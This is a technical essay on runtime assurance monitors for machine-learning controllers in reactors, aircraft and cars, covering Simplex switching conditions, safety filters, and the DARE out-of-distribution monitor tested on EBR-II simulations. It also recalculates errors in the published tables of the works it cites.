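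Reliable automation can make the problem worse, because people check less and lose practice when the system is nearly always right. Stein cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not fly the manual recovery needed. Stein notes that automation bias alone does not explain the accident, but the accident shows how skills can fail when people suddenly have to take over from automation.

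Adding a second person may not help much. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Making people feel personally accountable for the result reduced errors, as did training that included deliberate automation failures, but neither eliminated them. A plant with a camera-based fire watch could therefore switch the system off now and then without warning the crew, and time how long someone takes to reach the room.

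## Can a simple monitor keep a machine-learning controller within safe limits?

A backup helps only if something switches to it in time. Nuclear plants addressed a version of this problem with the reactor protection system, long before anyone proposed learned controllers. This system trips the reactor based only on plant measurements, without access to the control system's internal logic. The same trip therefore covers a rise in pressure caused by an operator's mistake, a stuck valve or a badly programmed controller.

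The protection system is an independent monitor, a separate device or program that checks a component's output or the plant's state and can override the component. This suits a trained model because a reviewer can still read the rule that limits the effects of the model's commands. The protection system already has to cope with a malfunctioning control system, but a learned controller might combine actions in ways the plant's safety analysts never considered, such as moving rods and changing the coolant flow at once. The protection system's set points protect the plant only if the analysis covered the worst that the controller can do.

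### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to a 2001 paper by Sha, is a general form of this arrangement. An unverified controller runs the plant while a simpler, verified one stands by. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes four parts: a primary controller that performs well but that engineers cannot fully verify, a backup controller, a monitor that checks for imminent violations of the safety limits, and a switch. Engineers have to verify every part except the primary controller.

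Simplex is one kind of runtime assurance, which means checking a component while it operates and overriding it when necessary. Another kind is a safety filter, which adjusts a dangerous command instead of handing control to a backup. For example, if a model commands a cooling valve to close fully, the filter may change the command so that the valve closes only halfway.

Neither kind of monitor verifies the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a monitor's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that the controller acts freely only while the conditions that make this safe still hold. Engineers have to work out those conditions in advance.

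### When the monitor has to switch

Switching to the backup controller at the safety limit is too late, because the backup needs time to act. A state is safe if every variable is within its limit. Let S be the set of safe states, and R the set of states from which the backup, once in charge, keeps the plant inside S from then on. S contains all of R, plus some states from which the backup can't keep the plant safe. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

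Suppose the monitor takes a measurement and leaves the primary controller in charge. Let Δ be the longest time for which that controller can go on affecting the plant before a later decision to switch takes effect. It includes the wait for the next check and the delays in measuring, deciding and switching. Let Reach(x, Δ) be every state the plant could get to from state x within that time, whatever the controller commands. The monitor may leave the controller in charge only if:

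Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

If the condition holds, the plant stays in R until the next decision can take effect. At the next check, either the condition holds again or the monitor calls the backup, which takes over while the plant is still in R. The same argument applies at every check, so the plant stays safe if it started in a state that met the condition. The proof requires no assumptions about the primary controller, so it holds for an untrained network as well as a good one.

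Finding R is the difficult part. In a plant with many interacting variables, engineers usually settle for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside R, so the monitor switches earlier than necessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a "perfect" filter as one that intervenes only when the next action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which some controller could keep it safe. Building such a filter would require exact knowledge of how the plant behaves.

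### A temperature limit, worked through

Suppose a learned controller heats a coolant loop that must stay below 350°C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 2°C per second. The backup switches the heater off and opens a cooling valve, and the rate of rise then falls steadily to zero over four seconds.

| Step | Calculation | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | | 350 |
| Rise before the next check | 0.5 s × 2 | −1 |
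| Rise during the sensor's delay | 1.5 s × 2 | −3 |
| Rise while the monitor decides and the valve opens | 3 s × 2 | −6 |
| Rise while the cooling takes hold | ½ × 4 s × 2 | −4 |
| Latest switching point with a perfect sensor | | 336 |
| Sensor error | | −3 |
| Latest switching point | | 333 |

In general:

switching point = limit − rd − r²/(2b) − e

Here r is the highest possible rate of rise, d is the total delay, b is how quickly cooling reduces that rate, and e is the largest sensor error. In the example, d is 5 seconds and b is 0.5°C per second per second.

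Each degree of sensor error the designer allows for narrows the operating range by one degree. If the loop works best at 330°C, allowing for an error of 3°C leaves 3°C between that temperature and the monitor's switching point, and allowing for 6°C leaves none. An error larger than the allowance is worse, because the monitor switches too late. If the designer allowed for 3°C but the sensor drifts to read 5°C too low, the monitor switches at a true temperature of 338°C, and the loop can peak at 352°C.

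The monitor could switch later if it also measured how fast the temperature was rising. Suppose the temperature is rising at 0.5°C per second and the heater can increase that rate by at most 0.1°C per second each second. The temperature can then rise 3.75°C during the delays and another 1°C before the cooling stops the rise, so the switching point increases to about 342°C. But calculating the rate magnifies measurement noise. If two readings taken one second apart are each wrong by 0.5°C in opposite directions, the calculated rate is wrong by 1°C per second, which is half the maximum rate. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but adds delay.

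The formula depends only on the fastest rise that the equipment allows, not on the model. A designer therefore has to know that figure or enforce it with a limiter that the model cannot bypass. In the simulated salt-cooled reactor of *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, the control rod moves at no more than about 0.3 millimetres per second, or 5% of full power per minute, whatever power target the learned supervisor chooses.

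### An aircraft that steers itself on the ground

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering follows that estimate. Three other programs estimate the same distance without the network. The preferred one adds up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. Another looks for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The last adds up accelerations from inertial sensors and is used when neither of the others is available.

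A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The system then uses the aircraft's present position and predicted stopping place to choose between normal speed, slow and halt. The predicted stopping place serves the same purpose as the rd and r²/(2b) terms in the temperature example. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops.

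To test this, the team deliberately trained the network badly, first using only morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, then using only afternoon images and running it at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no failure rate, so this is evidence that the arrangement can work, but little evidence of how reliably it does. The team also proved mathematically that the selector and the program that orders a halt follow their specifications, but that proof doesn't help if the selected position estimate is wrong.

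Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite navigation gives a position without interpreting images.

### Collision avoidance with a list of right answers

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, poses an easier problem because it has a complete specification. It looks up its advice (turn left, turn right or carry on) in tables that engineers calculated in advance. The tables take up about four gigabytes, more than most aircraft computers can hold. Neural networks can compress the tables but introduce errors. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that one compressed version was unsafe in closed loop, where each piece of advice changes the aircraft positions that determine the next.

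Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, keep the network but add a "safety net". They fixed the speeds of both aircraft, divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes, and tried to prove for each box that the network's advice matches the table's. A fast verification program settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower ones spent 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The system stores the original table entries for every box without a proof. In flight, a check module finds the current box and uses the stored entry if there is one, and the network otherwise. This check is only a lookup, whereas a Simplex monitor predicts danger.

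Christensen, Stefani and colleagues applied the idea to simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored a correction for each wrong answer.

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MB |
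| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MB |

In the vertical system, the corrections cover roughly 800,000 grid points and take up 99% of the memory. Both systems respond in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, and they need to respond only once a second.

Christensen and colleagues conclude that even their worst network could be certified, because the stored corrections fix every error and a better network only makes the system smaller. This is the strongest case that a monitor makes the model's quality irrelevant, but it has limits. The guarantee covers only the grid points, and an encounter between them gets the advice for the nearest one. The boxes that Damour and colleagues used also cover everything between the points. Christensen and colleagues also estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 10,000 times as many states as theirs.

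The larger obstacle for a plant is that no table lists the right command for every combination of measurements, let alone every camera image. If such a table exists and fits in memory, the plant doesn't need the network.

### A reactor controller with a safety filter

Park's *PINN-Based Digital Twin and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous SMR Load-Following Control* tests a safety filter on a simulated small reactor that produces 160 megawatts of heat. A conventional PID controller moves the rods, a policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the feedwater and the turbine valve, and a neural network forecasts slow effects such as xenon build-up. The filter then checks that the combined command keeps the fuel cladding below 344°C, changes power by no more than 5% per minute, and keeps the boiling ratio above 1.3. This ratio is the heat flow at which steam would blanket the fuel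 divided by the actual heat flow, so a higher number is safer.

Let h be the smallest of the three margins. The filter picks the command closest to the requested one that satisfies:

dh/dt + 0.5h ≥ 0

The margin may shrink by at most half its current size per unit of time. A large margin may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls towards zero as the margin does, so in theory the plant never crosses the limit. The filter changed fewer than 2% of commands in steady operation and about 15% during rapid changes.

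Park compared three controllers while the demand for power stepped from 100% to 80% and back.

| Controller | Accumulated power error | Largest power error | Lowest boiling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 27.3 | 16.2% | 2.58 |
| Learned controller alone | 16.7 | 15.4% | 2.43 |
| Combined controller with filter | 6.7 | 40.4% | 2.15 |

The filtered controller followed the demand most closely overall, but it had the largest single error and the lowest boiling ratio. Park explains that the filter allowed a more aggressive response because the boiling ratio was still well above 1.3. Since plain PID control kept the highest ratio of the three, the filter never had to prevent an accident in this test.

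It looks more doubtful that the filter enforced the power limit. At 5% per minute, a 20-point change takes four minutes, and the lag from a single step of that size would raise the root-mean-square error over the 50-minute run above 3%. Park reports 1.54% for the filtered controller, so the power apparently changed faster than the filter should have allowed. The paper's claim of zero safety violations is based on the boiling ratio.

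The filter also relies on a neural network to predict how each command will change the margin. The network's error averaged 2.1% against the simulation that produced its training data. Park altered several plant parameters by 5% to 15% to test robustness, but a wrong prediction could still make the filter approve a harmful command. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter to safety, as set out in its 2024 assessment of regulatory gaps. A plant with Park's filter would still need an ordinary trip system as a backup.

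Another approach is to test the controller thoroughly before use. *A Deterministic Assurance Framework for Licensable Explainable AI Grid-Interactive Nuclear Control* (Ibrahim and Lim, 2025) tests a learned controller on a simulated reactor during severe grid disturbances, with pass-or-fail limits that include zero time in an unsafe state. The learned controller passed every test, while carefully tuned PID and fuzzy-logic controllers failed some of the harshest ones. Each result comes from a single run of a fixed scenario, so a slightly different disturbance might lead to a different outcome. A runtime monitor would still be working if that happened, and a controller that has passed such tests should need it less often.

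### Does the model's quality still matter?

The Simplex proof holds however badly the primary controller performs, but it assumes that the backup always works. The earlier estimate for a digital trip system was a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million per demand. If a controller forces one trip a year, that system would leave the plant unprotected about once in 770,000 years. If a bad model forces a trip every day, the same system would leave the plant unprotected about once in 2,100 years.

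A strict enough monitor can make any model safe, but it also makes the model less useful. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor that raises a warning for every input, which makes the network safe but useless. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), an interviewee complained that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor" when it should come from both. The study also notes that designers have to show that the less trusted model cannot interfere with the monitor, which can complicate the design.

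The trip calculation above also assumes the trip system is equally likely to fail whatever the controller has done. That assumption can be badly wrong for a monitor whose effectiveness engineers have only estimated by testing.

### When training makes the monitor less effective

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested a simple monitor on a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and the monitor, a conventional program, used lidar (a laser sensor that the network did not use) to detect obstacles and brake. They saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training and ran each one through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

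The researchers first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each run with the monitor, which could brake only during the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This setup let them identify exactly which crashes the monitor prevented and calculate the share prevented, which they call its coverage. It also meant that a false alarm could never cause a crash.

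The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. If the monitor's coverage had stayed the same as with the second version, the fifth version with the monitor would have had 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all traffic levels, but it had 0.174.

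The network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. A drop in the share of crashes the monitor prevents does not by itself make a car more dangerous. Suppose the monitor prevents 95% of easy crashes and 20% of hard ones, and the network produces 90 easy and 10 hard ones. About 12 or 13 crashes remain. If training only removes 80 of the easy ones, the share prevented drops from about 88% to 58%, but only eight or nine crashes remain. The total rises only if training also adds hard ones. If the network produces 10 easy and 20 hard crashes after training, between 16 and 17 remain, even though without the monitor it would now crash 30 times instead of 100.

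The same thing could happen in the temperature example. Suppose an early version of the controller sometimes lets the temperature creep up, and the monitor catches it every time. More training fixes this, but the new version also learns to slow the coolant pump while the heater is on. This raises the temperature by 3°C per second, while the designer had assumed a maximum of 2°C per second. The monitor still switches at 333°C, but the loop can now reach 357°C even with an accurate sensor.

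Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Their car was unrealistically dangerous, crashing every few kilometres even at its best. Between the first version and the fifth, training made it safer both with and without the monitor. The result still matters to anyone who wants to update a model without repeating the whole assessment. One stated aim of the aviation standard that Cofer's team followed is to let a manufacturer change the complex function without recertifying the aircraft, provided that the monitors are good enough. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the model and the monitor together after every change.

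That conclusion applies to monitors whose coverage has been measured. If engineers have proved that the plant stays in R under any command the equipment can carry out, retraining does not weaken the proof. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the safety claim rests on measured coverage or on such a proof.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask, but do not answer, whether training a controller on the monitor's alerts would make the problem worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports somewhat encouraging results. On simulated benchmark tasks, controllers trained with a filter in place committed no violations and performed at least as well as controllers without one. But the theory assumes a perfect filter, so it does not cover a monitor that misses some hazards.

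### Missing sensors

A monitor can check only what it can measure, and the most important quantity may have no sensor. For example, no instrument reads the boiling ratio directly. It has to be calculated from power, flow, pressure and temperature, and any error in that calculation reduces the margin just as a sensor error does. A fire-watch monitor without its own heat or smoke sensor would have to repeat the model's task. A designer can instead check whether the model's input resembles its training data, but that check doesn't measure the state of the plant.

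Sharing a sensor is also a weakness. If the controller and the monitor both use a thermometer that reads 20°C too low, the controller heats the loop to 350°C while the monitor registers 330°C and does nothing. This is a good reason to give control and protection separate sensors, as Combustion Engineering did.

Sensors can also become unavailable during operation. Cofer's aircraft switches to another source, but its last resort, inertial sensing, becomes less accurate over time. If an inertial sensor has a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position estimate is wrong by 2 metres after 20 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The monitor should gradually widen its error allowance, and then stop the aircraft.

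### Unnecessary trips

An unnecessary trip interrupts electricity generation, subjects the plant to a sudden temperature change and makes its cooling systems run needlessly. Suppose the heated loop runs at 330°C and the readings scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1°C. By chance, about one reading in 740 will exceed the switching point of 333°C. With two independent readings a second, the backup would take over more than 200 times a day. If the loop runs at 327°C instead, that falls to about once in 16 years, provided that the scatter still follows a normal distribution so far from the average, which may not be true of real sensors.

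Using the monitor safely therefore means giving up three degrees of operating temperature. The designer could require two high readings in a row, but waiting for the second adds half a second of delay, so the switching point must be another degree lower.

In the car experiment, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. The simulation ran at ten steps a second, so a rate of 0.6% means one false alarm every 17 seconds on average, though some of these probably came in clusters from a single event. A real car that braked so often would be intolerable to ride in, and the driver behind might run into it.

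*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for evaluating a monitor. Safety gain is how much danger the monitor removes, residual hazard is how much remains compared with a perfect model, and availability cost is how much useful operation the monitor prevents. In the heavier traffic, Terrosi and colleagues' monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre with the second version of the network and 0.31 with the fifth, while the remaining crashes rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre. Reporting only the safety gain would leave out the remaining crashes and the constant braking.

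An intermediate step makes a false alarm less disruptive. Cofer's aircraft can slow down before it stops, and a plant could reduce power at one set point and trip at a higher one. The lower set point can then be cautious because reaching it does not shut the plant down, but the higher one still has to meet the full calculation.

### Functions with no simple safe state

Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft that stops on a runway may be in the path of another that is landing, so Cofer's team tried to avoid unnecessary stops there. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. A reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after it trips, so its safe state depends on cooling that must keep working for days.

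In such cases the backup must actively control the system, and engineers must prove that it can do so from every state in R. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that a provably safe backup can be hard to build, and proposes a design in which neither controller needs a proof in advance. The backup repeatedly proposes a complete series of commands that should take the system to safety. The monitor lets the primary controller act only after calculating that its next action, followed by the proposed series, would be safe. If the check fails, the system carries out the last series that passed. In one simulation, 15 aircraft crossed a circle under this scheme and stayed 1,500 feet apart, although imperfect neural networks supplied the collision-avoidance logic.

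The trusted part is now the calculation that predicts the effects of the commands. For an aircraft, well-known equations describe its motion over the next minute or so. A reactor's cooling plan may have to cover many hours, during which pumps can fail and operators can step in. The longer the plan, the more of these events the calculation has to allow for. If it allows for too few, the monitor may approve an unsafe plan, and if it allows for too many, the monitor may reject every plan.

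## Can a monitor tell when a model's output should not be trusted?

The hottest point in a reactor's fuel usually has no thermometer, because the fuel bundle leaves little room for one. If a model estimates that temperature, a monitor has no measurement to compare the estimate with, but it can check whether the model's input resembles its training data. This check is called out-of-distribution detection, and it relies on the tendency of neural networks to do well between their training examples and badly beyond them. If an input is too unlike the training data, the monitor rejects the output, even though it cannot check whether the output is right.

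### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads traffic signs and was designed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions its makers planned for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training pictures may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail on a sign that the pictures do cover, because of how its developers set up the training. An out-of-distribution monitor has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare one, but it will probably miss the last case because the input resembles the training pictures.

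Inputs can also become unfamiliar while a system is in service. Hodge and colleagues list causes such as a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has started to vibrate, heavier fog than the designers expected, and software that treats a Fahrenheit reading as Celsius.

Resemblance to the training data is therefore only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, "out-of-model-scope", for inputs on which a particular model fails, however familiar they look. The fire detector that flags firemen fails on such inputs. Its training pictures contained plenty of firemen, so an out-of-distribution monitor would not classify another one as unusual.

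### Estimating the fuel temperature at EBR-II

Idaho National Laboratory tested an out-of-distribution monitor on part of the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), research software that recommends actions to reactor operators. According to *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020), NAMAC uses several digital twins. One estimates the plant's state, another predicts the effect of each possible action, and the system ranks the actions by the safety margins they would leave. If the first twin gets the fuel temperature wrong, the recommendation may be wrong too.

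The test used a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in which two pumps push liquid sodium through the core. In the simulated accident, one pump slows down and the other speeds up to compensate. A neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature ten times a second from measurements of the total sodium flow and the temperature in the upper plenum, where hot sodium collects after leaving the core. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 10°C of the simulated value.

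*An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation). DARE stores the network's training data, including the correct fuel temperatures, and checks each new combination of inputs and output against that data.

The check is much stronger when it covers the network's output as well as its inputs. For example, the training data contain many points near a flow of 350 kilograms per second and a plenum temperature of 520°C, so those inputs alone would not seem unusual. But if the network estimates a fuel temperature of 690°C from them, DARE gives the estimate a score of zero, because fuel that hot appears in the training data only with much lower flows and higher plenum temperatures.

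### How DARE calculates its score

DARE first scores the new point against individual training points. The score is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. For each quantity, the user sets an interpolation length, which controls how quickly the score falls. The function that turns distance into a score is called a kernel. The default kernel simplifies to:

K = 0.2^(2u), where u = √[(d₁/ℓ₁)² + (d₂/ℓ₂)² + (d₃/ℓ₃)²]

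Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences in flow, plenum temperature and fuel temperature, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the interpolation lengths. DARE averages K over the N nearest training points so that a single stray point cannot justify an output. It then multiplies the average by the network's accuracy in training and accepts the output if the result reaches a threshold. In the EBR-II tests, N was 3, the threshold was 0.5, and the researchers set the training accuracy to 1 so that only the distances mattered.

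The table shows the score against one training point when only one temperature differs and its interpolation length is 20°C.

| Difference | Share of the interpolation length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0% | 1 |
| 4.3°C | 21.5% | 0.5 |
| 10°C | 50% | 0.2 |
| 20°C | 100% | 0.04 |

Shorthill and colleagues say that a threshold of 0.5 means the new point is, on average, within 50% of the interpolation length for each quantity. Their formulas give a much stricter limit. A point that differs by 50% of that length in one quantity scores only 0.2, and a point that differs by that much in all three scores about 0.06.

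The confusion probably comes from treating the interpolation length as a radius in some places and a diameter in others. *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models* (Chen, Bao and Dinh, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, explicitly defines the length as a diameter, measured where the score is 0.2. The mistake is conservative, since the monitor rejects more than the description suggests, but an engineer who relied on the description would set the wrong length.

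### One decision by hand

Suppose the flow is 350 kilograms per second, the plenum temperature is 520°C, and the network estimates a fuel temperature of 650°C. The interpolation lengths are 20 kilograms per second for the flow and 20°C for each temperature. The training points below are invented for the example.

| | Flow (kg/s) | Plenum (°C) | Fuel (°C) | u | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New point | 350 | 520 | 650 | | |
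| Training point A | 352 | 521 | 648 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Training point B | 348 | 518 | 649 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Training point C | 346 | 522 | 646 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

For point A, the differences are 2, 1 and 2. Dividing each by 20 gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, whose squares add up to 0.0225. The square root is 0.15, and 0.2 to the power of 0.3 is 0.62. The average of the three scores is 0.54, so DARE accepts the estimate.

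If the network had estimated 660°C from the same measurements, and the nearest training points were unchanged, the average would be 0.13 and DARE would reject the estimate. DARE would also reject the original estimate if the interpolation lengths were 5 instead of 20, because the average would be only 0.10.

DARE in effect compares the network's estimate with a lookup in the network's training data. It accepts an estimate only if the three training points average at least 0.5, so at least one must score 0.5 or more. That point's fuel temperature must be within 4.3°C of the network's estimate, and its flow and plenum temperature must be within 4.3 units of the new measurements. An accepted estimate can therefore be wrong by more than 10°C only if the true fuel temperature differs by more than 5.7°C from the one stored for almost the same measurements.

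That works well with two inputs, but it gets harder as the number of inputs grows. If three quantities each differ from a training point by 10% of their interpolation length, the score is 0.57. If all fourteen measurements that the simulation records differ by that much, the score drops to 0.30. The designer then needs longer interpolation lengths or far more training data. The problem is larger for camera images, which have thousands of pixels. Shorthill and colleagues leave models with many inputs to future work.

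### What the tests found

The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated accidents and gave DARE the same data. They ran three test sets of 255 accidents each. One resembled the training data, one included hotter fuel (up to 728°C, compared with 698°C in training), and one had colder fuel. Each accident lasted 200 seconds and produced 2,000 estimates, or 510,000 per set.

A false acceptance means that the monitor passes a wrong output, and a false rejection means that it blocks a correct one. The last column corrects an error in the published table.

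| Test set | Network's estimates that were wrong | Wrong estimates accepted | Correct estimates rejected, as published | Correct estimates rejected, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 15.7% | 0 | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Hotter | 21.3% | 0 | 68.4% | 59.9% |
| Colder | 23.8% | 0 | 46.0% | 46.0% |

DARE made no false acceptances, although the network made about 310,000 wrong estimates. This is a strong result, but successive estimates are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical, so the 765 accidents are a better measure of the number of independent tests than the 1.5 million estimates. These counts do not directly give the failure probability over many demands. The training and test data also came from the same simulation, so the tests could not reveal a mistake in the simulation.

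The drawback was a large number of false rejections, which depended strongly on the interpolation length. In one accident from the similar set, the monitor rejected 31.5% of the correct estimates at a length of 5 and 9.8% at a length of 20. In one of the hotter accidents, it rejected 92.3% even at a length of 20, because only about the first 25 seconds resembled anything in the training data.

### Mistakes in the published tables

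According to the published count for the hotter set, DARE rejected 348,923 correct estimates and no wrong ones. But a separate table shows that the network made 108,590 wrong estimates on that set. DARE accepted none of these, so it must have rejected them all. Subtracting them from the 348,923 leaves 240,333 rejected correct estimates, or 59.9% of the 401,410 correct estimates. The published 68.4% is the share of all estimates, correct and wrong, that DARE rejected.

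For the colder set, the report gives the network without DARE an F1 score of 1.00. The F1 score combines the share of accepted estimates that are correct with the share of correct estimates that are accepted. A perfect score is impossible because the network made 121,195 wrong estimates. The score should be 0.865. A smaller error affects the similar set, where one table gives 80,130 wrong estimates and another gives 80,310, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

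None of these corrections affects the main finding of no false acceptances, and the largest makes DARE look better. But they show why an assessor should recalculate a monitor's results from the raw counts. The work also appeared as a journal article, *Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions used in nuclear power plant instrumentation*. Anyone quoting the rejection rates should compare its tables with these.

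### A drifting thermometer

In a further test, the researchers made the plenum thermometer's reading drift above the true temperature by 0.1°C per second. When the reactor was steady, the network's estimates rose with the false reading and DARE's score fell. DARE rejected every estimate that was wrong by more than 10°C. When the drift happened during a loss-of-flow accident, DARE rejected all 1,310 of the network's wrong estimates, but also 376 (54%) of the 691 correct ones.

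A real thermometer usually drifts over months, but DARE scores each estimate separately, so a 10°C error would get the same score whether it built up over a year or over 100 seconds. Shorthill and colleagues therefore suggest using a falling score as a sign that a sensor needs calibration.

DARE fails to detect sensor drift that makes one familiar state look like another. Suppose the training data include a flow of 350 kilograms per second with a plenum temperature of 530°C and a fuel temperature of 665°C. At the same flow, the true plenum temperature is now 520°C and the fuel is at 650°C, but the plenum thermometer reads 10°C too high. The network estimates a fuel temperature of 665°C, which is 15°C too high, and DARE finds a perfect match with the training data. A second thermometer would expose the fault, so DARE can't replace the comparison between redundant channels.

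### Tuning removes the safety margin

Shorthill and colleagues also searched for the interpolation lengths that gave the fewest false rejections on the training data without any false acceptances. The best lengths were 26.8 kilograms per second for flow and 22.8°C for plenum temperature. With these settings, DARE rejected 5.9% of the correct estimates in the training data. On the similar test set it rejected 6.8%, but it accepted some wrong estimates.

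The report gives conflicting figures for how many accepted estimates were wrong, about 500 in the text and 2% in the table, which would be about 8,000. Either way, the search had extended the interpolation lengths as far as the training data allowed, so slightly different data were enough to cause false acceptances. The researchers recommend choosing shorter lengths to leave a margin.

The earlier version of the method had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues also tuned their settings on training data. On new accidents of the same kind, 4.4% of the estimates their monitor accepted were wrong, compared with 5.5% on more severe accidents. Those percentages make the monitor look better than it was, because most of the network's estimates were correct. Of the 4,719 wrong estimates in the first group, the monitor accepted 635, or 13%.

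The change from that result to zero false acceptances is encouraging, but the two tests used different accidents and settings, so the method itself may not have improved that much. Chen and Bao, in *DARE*, the laboratory's page for the software, describe it as still in an early "alpha" phase and tested on only two types of neural network.

### The model and the monitor share their data

DARE uses the same training data as the network it checks, which is its most serious weakness as an independent monitor. If the simulation gives fuel temperatures that are 15°C too low, the network learns the wrong values and DARE confirms them. Similarly, a DARE-style monitor for the fire detector would compare a picture of a fireman with similar training pictures, find that most are labeled "fire", and accept the false alarm.

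Chen and colleagues reply that people can inspect training data for mistakes, which they can't do with a network's weights. This is a fair point. DARE can show an engineer the three stored points behind each acceptance, and the engineer can check them against a different simulation or an experiment. But until somebody does that check, a high score means that the network agrees with its training data, which may be wrong.

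A monitor that limits the plant's state doesn't have this weakness if it uses its own sensor. A suitable measurement, even an indirect one, is usually better evidence than a comparison with training data. DARE is most useful for quantities such as peak fuel temperature, for which the only alternative is another calculation.

### Should a monitor reject correct answers?

DARE rejected more than half of the network's correct estimates in the hotter accidents. Shorthill and colleagues defend these rejections by arguing that a correct estimate isn't necessarily trustworthy. If no training data support an estimate, nobody can tell at the time whether the network has learned something general or is right by chance.

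In the three test sets, between 31% and 63% of the estimates that DARE rejected were wrong, while none of those it accepted were. An operator who saw a rejected estimate would have had no way to tell whether it was wrong.

Another study of the NAMAC twin shows that a network can be right by chance. In *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023) tested a network on accidents very different from its training data. Some of its estimates matched the simulation, but its predicted temperatures did not follow the simulated trend over time. The researchers concluded that the matching estimates should still count as unsupported.

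The argument is weaker for a model that has learned the underlying physics. Engineers can train a network to obey equations for heat and fluid flow, and it may then work well beyond its training data. Shorthill and colleagues accept that DARE would severely reduce the usefulness of such a network.

False rejections also tend to come in the hotter accidents, when operators would most want to know the fuel temperature. DARE rejected 68% of all estimates in those accidents. The plant would need a backup, such as a conventional calculation that gives a cautious upper limit on that temperature.

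More training data would reduce the problem, and simulated accidents are fairly easy to produce. Shorthill and colleagues suggest spacing the training points more closely than the interpolation length, but that is not close enough with a threshold of 0.5. If two points are 20°C apart and the interpolation length is also 20°C, an estimate halfway between them scores 0.2 against each, so DARE rejects it. The engineers would also have to think of the right accidents to simulate, and they need the monitor most for accidents that nobody thought of.

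### Asking several networks

Other monitors estimate how uncertain the model is. In a common method, called an ensemble, developers train perhaps ten networks on the same data from different random starting points. The monitor accepts the average answer if the networks roughly agree and rejects the answers if they are widely spread. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, requires less training because it uses one network and repeats the calculation with different units switched off at random.

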